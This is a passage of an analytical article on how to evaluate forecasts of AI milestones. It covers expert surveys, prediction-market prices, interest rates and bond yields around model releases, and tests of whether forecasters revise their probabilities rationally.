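Adamczewski objects that this curve-fitting method treats an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same error near 50%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. If the milestone took longer, the respondent's own answer would get a log score of −2.3 and the curve would get −8.5. An evaluator who used the curve would penalise the respondent for the surveyors' choice of fitting method.

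Adamczewski estimated that the method fit more than 15% of the answers he examined extremely poorly. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he switched to curves that matched all three points, so the fitting method matters much more for scoring individuals than for scoring the group. Gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually, so they can't represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

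### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

Suppose a survey has only two respondents, Early and Late, whose medians are three and ten years. Analysts can combine their forecasts by averaging either the probabilities they give for each deadline or the dates they give for each probability.

| Chance of arrival | Early | Late | Averaging dates | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
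| 50% | 3 years | 10 years | 6.5 years | 5.2 years |
| 90% | 10.0 years | 33.2 years | 21.6 years | 23.5 years |

Averaging probabilities gives an earlier median here and a wider distribution, because it keeps both Early's high chance of a quick arrival and Late's long tail. The difference grows much larger if a third respondent has a median of 1,000 years. The average of the three medians is then 338 years, while averaging the probabilities gives a median of 11.8 years.

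Real surveys contain answers like that. Among the 2023 respondents who gave years, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the average was 1,310 years. For a similar question about automating every occupation, the median was 70 years and the average about 784,000. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a milder case from a survey in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI less strictly, as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose any year up to 5000. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and the average was 2081. With about 163 dated answers, one person choosing 5000 instead of 2040 would have raised the average by 18 years.

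AI Impacts averages probabilities, which limits how far one extreme answer can move the result. But the average barely changes if a respondent gives a milestone a 0.1% chance instead of 1%. Adamczewski uses the median respondent instead, which gives the same curve whether the median is taken over dates or probabilities, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

Averaging forecasters' probabilities also gives a better Brier score than the average of their individual scores. For a four-year deadline, Early's 60.3% and Late's 24.2% average about 42.3%. If the milestone arrives in time, the combined forecast scores 0.333, while their individual scores average 0.366. If it doesn't, the combined forecast scores 0.179 and the individual average is 0.211. Either way, the improvement equals the square of half the gap between the two probabilities, so a good score for a survey's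 combined forecast doesn't show that the respondents were individually accurate.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date, but respondents put it decades later.

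| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the latest survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), an early summary of the 2022 survey, gave 2059 instead of 2060.

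In 2023 the combined forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 but full automation of labor (FAOL) only a 20% chance by 2051. If HLMI implies FAOL, those forecasts contradict each other. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that respondents to the FAOL question had first considered four particular occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of harder cases. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption could also complicate scoring, because after a major war an evaluator would have to decide whether the HLMI forecast still counted.

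Both questions included an instruction to ignore adoption, which rules out an explanation some readers give for the gap. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Quoting one date without the other hides this inconsistency. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six reported only the HLMI result, one reported both, and none reported only FAOL. He recommends treating the questions as two wordings of one question and weighting them equally, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Using the combined figure prevents people from picking the date they prefer, though few respondents to either question would give 2073 as their own estimate.

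### What moved between the surveys

The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts had also expanded its sample from researchers at two conferences to researchers at six publication venues, which could have shifted the date by itself. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and old venues had similar opinions. The shift was also statistically significant among the respondents who gave years.

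In the next survey, the predicted date moved from 2047 to 2042. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait fell from 24 years to 18, although the surveys were only 14 months apart. The results came out in September 2026, but an evaluator should score them as forecasts from December 2024, when the respondents answered. That was seven months before AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so the 2042 date doesn't measure what researchers believed when the results came out.

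### Who answers, and how carefully

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of the 2023 survey because only 15% of those invited responded, and thought researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to have opened it.

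Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how uneven response rates can affect a result. They invited four groups, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Share of invitations | Response rate | Share of responses | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 20% | 65% | 42% | 2040 |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 16% | 49% | 25% | 2048 |
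| Greek AI association | 46% | 10% | 15% | 2050 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2050 |

The overall median was 2040, the same as the most enthusiastic group's median. Weighting the groups by the number of people invited would probably have given a later date.

Grace and colleagues looked for non-response bias in 2023 and found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. But people within each group may still have answered because they found the subject exciting or alarming. If the same kinds of people reply each time, the bias will mostly cancel out in comparisons between surveys. Staff at the leading AI companies may be an exception. The surveyors think they are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. If these employees expect earlier dates than other researchers, the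 surveys could be missing part of the shift in forecasts.

Respondents also have little reason to think hard. Tournament organizers can offer prizes for accurate forecasts about next year, but a prize payable in 2047 would motivate few people, and most of today's respondents won't live to see 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in AI research isn't expertise in forecasting. The large effect of question wording suggests that many respondents worked out their answers on the spot.

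A large sample reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that respondents share. It can also give a false impression of agreement. The published charts show a narrow confidence interval around the average forecast, but Adamczewski shows that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. On the combined question about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

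The surveys are therefore better evidence of how researchers' expectations vary and change than of when HLMI will arrive. They asked researchers nearly the same questions over eight years, and no tournament has done this with as many researchers.

### Checking the narrower milestones

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, which an evaluator can check much sooner. The 2023 survey covered 39 of them, with about 250 estimates for each. The combined forecasts gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model both had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028.

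The evidence about earlier task forecasts is thin. Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* (2024) reports that Grace and colleagues thought their own 2016 survey had done a "fairly good job of forecasting" milestones. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University replied in the same article that many AI experts lack a good track record. Neither gave a score there, and "fairly good" could describe very different scores.

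For 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier. This suggests that the 2016 respondents expected many tasks too soon, but the evidence is later forecasts rather than outcomes. AI Impacts kept every original task in the survey, even those that might already have been achieved.

The definition of success makes these forecasts hard to score. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but not when it became feasible, which may have been long before. If no one has demonstrated the task, a respondent can still argue that a laboratory could have done it. An independent judge could estimate when each task became feasible, but that argument would still excuse only the forecasters who predicted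 early dates.

### The LEAP panel and conditional medians

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with members of the public. Anyone who asks such a panel when AGI will arrive has to decide how to handle members who think it may never arrive. One option is to ask for a date assuming AGI arrives before some distant year.

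Suppose the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Their unconditional median would be the date by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If they spread the remaining half of the conditional probability evenly between 2050 and 2100, that date would be about 2062.

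Quoting 2050 alone would therefore make these imagined experts sound more confident than they are, and could distort their score. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, a forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, but the 40% implied by their two answers would have a score of 0.16. The conditional date also doesn't show how likely an expert thinks AGI is. An expert who gave AGI a 1% chance this century and one who gave it 99% could both name 2050.

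Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents for the date by which HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing. The median answer was 2075, but this leaves out the 28 who chose "never". It is therefore close to a date conditional on HLMI arriving, though the survey didn't ask a conditional question. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

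LEAP's forecasts for nearer dates are easier to score. Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. If the institute can measure the true figure reliably, a result above 14% will show that the experts were closer. Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, so scoring many of these forecasts could show which group judged the near future better. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the major AI laboratories did.

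## Reading milestone dates from market prices

Unlike survey respondents, traders lose money if their dates are wrong. On an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a trader can buy a Yes contract, which pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline, or a No contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. People commonly read a Yes price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. According to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), total trading on the two exchanges since they opened passed $150 billion in April 2026.

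Share and bond prices also depend on what investors expect from AI, but it is much harder to infer a milestone's date from these prices because shares and bonds don't pay out when the milestone is reached.

### From a ladder of contracts to a distribution

Suppose Yes contracts on the same milestone cost $0.20, $0.40 and $0.55 for deadlines at the end of each of the next three years. If the prices are probabilities, they are three points on F, and subtracting each from the next gives the chance of arrival in the second year (20%) and the third (15%).

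| Year | Yes price for a deadline at the end of the year | Chance of arrival during the year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | 20% | 0.20/1.00 = 20% |
| 2 | $0.40 | 20% | 0.20/0.80 = 25% |
| 3 | $0.55 | 15% | 0.15/0.60 = 25% |

The chance of arrival is lower in the third year than in the second, but the hazard rate is the same. The median is about two-thirds of the way through the third year. The remaining 45% probability covers every later date and "never", and the prices give no information about how to divide it.

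Since F never falls as the deadline moves later, Yes on a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than Yes on one with an earlier deadline. Suppose Yes costs 40 cents on the two-year contract but 35 cents on the three-year contract. A trader could buy Yes on the three-year contract for 35 cents and No on the two-year contract for 60 cents.

| Milestone arrives | Three-year Yes pays | Two-year No pays | Total |
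|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| In the third year | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The trader spends 95 cents and gets back at least $1. If enough people do this, they push the three-year price up and the two-year price down until the mismatch disappears.

Small mismatches can last, however, because the trader may have to wait two years for the dollar, and 95 cents in a savings account at 4% would have grown to $1.03 by then. The trade is certain to beat the savings account only if the two contracts together cost less than about 92.5 cents. The contracts must also have the same criteria. If the three-year contract has a stricter test, a system could meet the two-year criteria but fail the three-year ones, and the trader could lose the money spent on both contracts.

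### Why a price isn't quite a probability

Interest also affects the price of a single contract. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 95% chance of happening, the contract pays out in three years, and the exchange pays no interest. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere, a dollar in three years is worth 1/1.04³, or 88.9 cents, today. Yes is therefore worth 0.95 × 88.9 = 84.5 cents, and No is worth 0.05 × 88.9 = 4.4 cents.

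Traders who want to make money will pay no more than 84.5 cents for Yes or 4.4 cents for No. Buying No therefore makes sense only if Yes costs more than 95.6 cents. When Yes costs between 84.5 and 95.6 cents, neither contract is worth buying, so traders have no reason to push the price towards 95 cents.

For a probability p, if d is today's value of a dollar paid at the deadline, this band runs from

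p × d to 1 − (1 − p) × d.

The range of prices at which neither Yes nor No is worth buying has a width of 1 − d, whatever the probability. Here d is the present value of a dollar paid when the contract resolves, so the width is the interest lost on the dollar that the Yes and No buyers lock up between them. That is 11 cents over three years and 32 cents over ten. A ten-year contract on something everyone knew to be impossible could therefore trade at 32 cents, and nobody would gain by betting against it. Many people forecast that AGI is at least ten years away.

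The same formula gives the range of probabilities that fit a given price. The three-year price of 55 cents fits any probability from 49% to 62%, and the two-year price of 40 cents fits any from 35% to 43%. The uncertainty is larger for the third year's hazard rate, which depends on the difference between the two probabilities. It is 25% if the prices are treated as probabilities, but it could be anything from 11% to 41%. If the milestone arrived in the third year, the three-year price would get a Brier score of 0.20, but the traders' beliefs might have scored anywhere from 0.15 to 0.26.

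These figures assume that both contracts pay at the deadline. A by-date contract can pay Yes as soon as the milestone arrives, which raises the lower end of the band. If traders knew that the event with a 95% chance would happen either one year from now or not at all, Yes would be worth 91 cents instead of 84.5.

An exchange can shrink the band by paying interest on open positions. In this example, a 4% rate would remove it, and a 3% rate would narrow it from 11 cents to about 3 cents. Before comparing prices from different exchanges or years, an evaluator needs to know what interest each contract earned at the time.

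Fees widen the band. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives Kalshi's trading fee as 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract, which peaks at 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract. With this fee, the band for the 95% event would run from about 83.5 to 95.8 cents.

Thin trading also makes some prices unreliable. Half the Kalshi contracts in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer, so the latest price may be out of date or reflect one person's order. If the highest offer to buy is 35 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 45 cents, a quoted price of 40 cents is only the midpoint.

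Traders also have to predict how judges will rule. If a milestone has a 95% chance of being achieved and judges have a 3% chance of rejecting a genuine achievement, the contract has only about a 92% chance of paying out. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI depends on what the company chooses to call its system, and a contract on a model's release depends on whether the company decides to release it.

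### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

Le tested how these prices compared with what happened, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He grouped the trades by subject and by time left before the contract closed. For each group, he estimated a slope, b, that corrects the prices. If there is no general bias towards Yes or No, the correction is

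corrected odds = (odds implied by the price)^b.

A slope of 1 means the prices need no correction. A slope above 1 means they were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. The table gives some slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours left | 2 days to a week left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
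| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A political contract that cost 70 cents a week before it closed had about an 83% chance of paying out. A weather contract at the same price in its last hour, when the slope was 0.69, had about a 64% chance. On Polymarket, political prices were again too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45, while sports and cryptocurrency both averaged 1.06.

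Other studies also found that calibration depends on the subject and the time left until expiry. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* found that calibration changed as sports contracts approached expiry. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that a single calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide these differences.

With more than a month left, prices were too close to 50% in every subject except entertainment. The time-value band could help explain this because it lets likely events trade below their true probability and unlikely ones above it. Le discusses several other possible causes, such as traders misjudging small probabilities, and says his data can't identify the right one.

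In Kalshi's political markets, large trades took place at worse-calibrated prices than single-contract trades. The calibration slope, which is 1 when prices are perfectly calibrated, was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The evidence for this pattern on Polymarket was weak.

Le has no separate category for AI, so an evaluator would have to guess which of his categories best fits AI contracts. Two of his slopes for contracts with more than a month left give quite different forecasts when applied to the ladder of prices.

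| Deadline | Price | Corrected as politics | Corrected as entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.20 | 8% | 21% |
| 2 years | $0.40 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 years | $0.55 | 59% | 55% |

The corrections barely change the three-year forecast, but the chance of arrival in the first year could be 8% or 21%. Neither correction is very trustworthy for AI milestones. Le's longest category combines contracts that have five weeks left with contracts that have years left, and he estimates that about half the variation between his slopes is noise. He also used only resolved contracts, so early resolution could bias his sample of long-dated contracts towards Yes.

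### AI markets on Manifold

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has thousands of resolved markets about AI. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* scored them at three points in their lives, using the Brier skill score:

1 − (Brier score) / (b × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of markets in the group that resolved Yes. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and someone who knows only that share and gives it as the probability every time gets 0.

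| Topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway through | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 34.7% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

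Three days after opening, the AI markets were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. Their skill score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.18, compared with 0.22 for always forecasting the base rate of 31.8%. Across all topics, the prices of new markets that took about a year to resolve contained almost no information beyond the base rate. Early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average, though the analyst thought thousands of markets about New Year's resolutions probably caused much of that.

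The high scores just before resolution are less useful than they look, because nobody knows that a milestone market is three days from resolving Yes until the milestone arrives. A commenter raised a similar objection to the sample, which excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, because nobody could have known either fact when the markets opened. The analyst accepted the criticism. Lehmann's remedy is to wait for each question's scheduled end, but that is difficult here because Manifold replaces the scheduled closing date with the actual one when a market resolves early.

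### Expected events and surprises

Investors adjust share prices before an expected event happens. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 without a milestone and $110 with it, and investors give the milestone a 90% chance. Ignoring interest and risk, the shares trade at $109. If the milestone arrives, they rise by $1, or 0.9%, although they are worth 10% more with the milestone than without it. If investors learn that it won't arrive, the shares fall by $9, or 8.3%.

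A small rise is therefore hard to interpret. The shares would also have risen by about 1% if the milestone had been worth 2% and investors had given it a 50% chance. To work out either the milestone's value or the probability investors gave it, an analyst needs a separate estimate of the other. A by-date contract might provide the probability.

A large change in the expected date can have little effect on a share's price. Suppose the milestone will add $10 to the same $100 share whenever it arrives, and investors discount future gains at 4% a year. If investors agree with Late, whose median is ten years, the share is worth $106.34. If they agree with Early, whose median is three years, it is worth $108.52. Moving the median seven years earlier raises the price by only 2%, which a disappointing sales report could easily offset.

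### The argument from real interest rates

If AI transforms the whole economy, it should affect much more than the shares of AI companies. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people could use real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to look for signs that investors expect such a transformation.

People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead by then. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A simple version of the standard model gives the real interest rate as roughly

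r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 percentage points.

A bond's yield depends on the growth people expect before it matures, so comparing the yields of bonds with different maturities can indicate when investors expect growth to speed up. The table shows how much higher yields would be if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 10% on a particular date.

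| Growth jumps after | Effect on 10-year yield | Effect on 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +8.0 points | +13.3 points |
| 20 years | None | +5.3 points |
| 28 years | None | +1.1 points |
| More than 30 years | None | None |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, uses standard theory to predict that long-term real rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI.

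We can't tell from this argument which explanation is right. Investors who expect AI early could in principle profit by betting that rates will rise, and their bets would push rates up. But someone who expects extinction has little reason to make a bet that pays off shortly before then. In a March 2026 recording, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

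Even high rates wouldn't reveal whether investors expected a good or a bad future. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Pricing Transformative AI* that extinction and the end of material scarcity have the same effect on asset prices in their model, because money has no use if nobody is alive to spend it or nobody needs it.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi also tested how investors reacted to AI news. In the first version of their study, US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 model-release dates in 2023 and 2024. The larger version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

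According to the argument from interest rates, yields should have risen if the releases made people expect transformative AI sooner. To test whether the fall in yields was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. The table gives the probability of results at least as extreme as the real ones if the releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds they tested. Metaculus's date is its median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system.

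| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 after which Metaculus's date was earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 after which Metaculus's date was later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields fell mainly around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Within 15 trading days either side of a release, long-term yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount. The correlation for 20-year Treasury yields was 0.59 in this window but only 0.17 in the longer one.

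It is less clear why yields didn't rise when Metaculus's date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those 13 releases weren't bad news about AI. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the average probability still rose by 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The evidence still depends on a small number of overlapping events, and 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. The results were similar when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one release, but dropping certain groups of two or three made them statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 and the share price of the chipmaker NVIDIA mostly moved no more than usual around these dates. Investors may have expected the releases, so this doesn't show that they thought the models were unimportant.

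*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines why estimates of the US natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, the paper's four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so the overall rise is not clear evidence that investors have started to expect transformative AI. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of the rise.

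Both studies found that rates fell around AI news, but their findings aren't independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch chose their AI dates based on earlier work, including Andrews and Farboodi's. The three-day windows also miss part of any reaction that begins early. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

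### Can anyone turn a yield into a date?

Inferring a change in timelines from a change in yields requires knowing how AI would affect interest rates, and economists disagree even about whether it would raise or lower them. Christensen and Rudebusch describe this disagreement within the Federal Reserve. Governor Michael Barr expected AI to raise the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Stephen Miran, while a governor, and Kevin Warsh, now the chair, argued that AI would lower costs and allow lower interest rates for some time.

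Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the original argument because economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth came mainly from new products, people might save more now to buy them later. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rates could stay flat or fall in some models, including ones with a growing variety of goods.

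Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more to be safe. The effect of extinction risk could be smaller than the model suggests, because someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction by 2050 still has reason to save for retirement in the other 70% of cases.

In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, uncertainty explains little of the fall in yields, so the average release must have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of extinction or the end of scarcity by about 0.098 points, or done some of both. Over 30 releases, that would add up to a drop of about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of those outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these figures seem surprisingly large, and they discuss how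 yields could fall even if investors expected AI to speed up growth.

Shareholders might receive most of the gains, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Or wealthy households might receive the gains and save much of the money, increasing demand for safe assets. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the evidence for this explanation is weak because the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

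If yields fell because investors expected less growth, investors may have become more doubtful about transformative AI, but if the cause was an expectation that AI would enrich shareholders, they may have started to expect transformative AI sooner. The movement in Metaculus's date fits the second explanation better, but bond prices alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

Business investment may be a more direct sign of what companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses technology companies' spending on AI to estimate the productivity boom those companies expect. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected economic growth with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate also relies on industry forecasts, so an evaluator couldn't use it as an independent check on those forecasts.

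## Judging forecasts by their revisions and by nearer milestones

Nobody can finish scoring forecasts of AGI until AGI arrives, and the censored scores cover only the years that have already passed. In the meantime, an evaluator can check how forecasters revise their dates and what they predict about nearer milestones.

### Why an honest date can keep receding

A forecaster can keep moving a date later without being evasive. Early assumes a constant hazard rate, so Early's median stays three years away however long the wait has been. If four years pass without the milestone and Early learns nothing else, the median date moves from year three to year seven, and Early's probability that the milestone arrives by year five falls from 69% to 21%.

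With other hazard rates, the date moves by more or less than the time that has passed. The table adds Narrow and a new forecaster, Torn, who gives equal probability to Early's forecast and to a constant hazard rate with a median of 30 years.

| Forecaster | Hazard rate | Median at the start | Median after four years without the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Rising | Year 3.0 | Year 4.06 |
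| Early | Constant | Year 3.0 | Year 7.0 |
| Torn | Falling | Year 7.8 | Year 19.2 |

Narrow now expects the milestone within about three weeks. Torn's date has moved more than eleven years later, because the wait has made the slower possibility much more likely. Both have revised correctly, given what they believed at the start.

Waiting alone can never move a median earlier, so if the median moves earlier, or stays the same during a long wait, the forecaster must have responded to news or changed their mind. If the forecaster published a full distribution, an evaluator can separate the effect of waiting from these other causes by deleting the part before today, scaling the rest up to 100%, and comparing the result with the new forecast. If Early's median at year four were year five instead of year seven, something other than waiting would have moved it two years earlier, and Early should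 be able to explain the change.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first weakly general AI system moved from April 2027 to August 2028, a shift of about 16 months in about 11 months. With a constant hazard rate and no news, it would have moved only 11 months, to about March 2028. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, but the other five months could also be due to a falling hazard rate, like Torn's, doubts that anyone would organise the required Turing test, or a change in who was forecasting.

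Over a longer period the date moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median for AGI went from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten years away by 2025. The change in probability was less dramatic than the change in the median. With a constant hazard rate, a 50-year median in 2020 implied a 19% chance of AGI by 2035. By 2025 that chance had risen to at least 50%. An honest forecast of 19% can rise to 50% up to 38% of the time. If it did so more often, the average of the later probabilities would be higher than 19%.

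Individual forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, which Sarma and colleagues consider a healthy response to evidence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then moved his median for a related milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An AI system meets this milestone when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The passage of time alone can't explain the earlier date, so it is reasonable to ask what evidence justified it.

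### How much should a forecaster's probabilities move?

An evaluator who can't judge the evidence can still check whether a forecaster changes their mind too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, total movement should equal the fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the squared changes should add up, on average, to the initial p(1 − p).

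The proof takes one revision at a time. If a forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A forecaster who expects her probability to rise should already have raised it, so q must equal p on average. The right-hand side therefore averages zero.

For example, Early revises its forecast for a four-year deadline once a year. The forecast starts at 60.3%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.239.

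| Milestone arrives | Early's chance of this | Early's successive probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 20.6% | 60%, 100% | 0.157 |
| In the second year | 16.4% | 60%, 50%, 100% | 0.261 |
| In the third year | 13.0% | 60%, 50%, 37%, 100% | 0.424 |
| In the fourth year | 10.3% | 60%, 50%, 37%, 21%, 100% | 0.684 |
| Later or never | 39.7% | 60%, 50%, 37%, 21%, 0% | 0.097 |

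Weighted by their probabilities, the five movements average 0.239, as the rule requires, but only the second row is close to that average. An evaluator who examined only milestones that missed their deadlines would conclude that Early hardly reacts to anything, while one who examined only milestones that arrived late but before the deadline would think Early overreacts.

This is also why one path proves little. Suppose another forecaster starts at 50%, rises to 80%, drops to 40% and then sees the milestone arrive. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.36. They total 0.61, more than twice the expected average, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25. However, totals of 0.61 or more could occur up to 41% of the time without pushing the average above 0.25. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can prove only that honest revisions produce a total above about 2.07 less than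 5% of the time. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% limit is closer to 1.31.

The test also works on questions that are still open, so it is useful for AGI forecasts. After the forecaster's first two revisions, from 50% to 80% and then to 40%, her movement was already 0.25, but her uncertainty had fallen by only 0.01. A similar pattern over many separate questions would suggest that she was overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their standard statistical test until total movement reaches at least 3. A forecaster would need about twelve resolved questions that started at 50% to reach that total on average, and more questions if the same developments in AI drove the answers.

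A forecaster can pass the test and still be inaccurate. If someone gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2040 and ignored all news, their forecast would show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they would pass for as long as the question stayed open. Simulations also included forecasters who started from the wrong probability but revised it correctly. With 100 series of forecasts, the test detected them only 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

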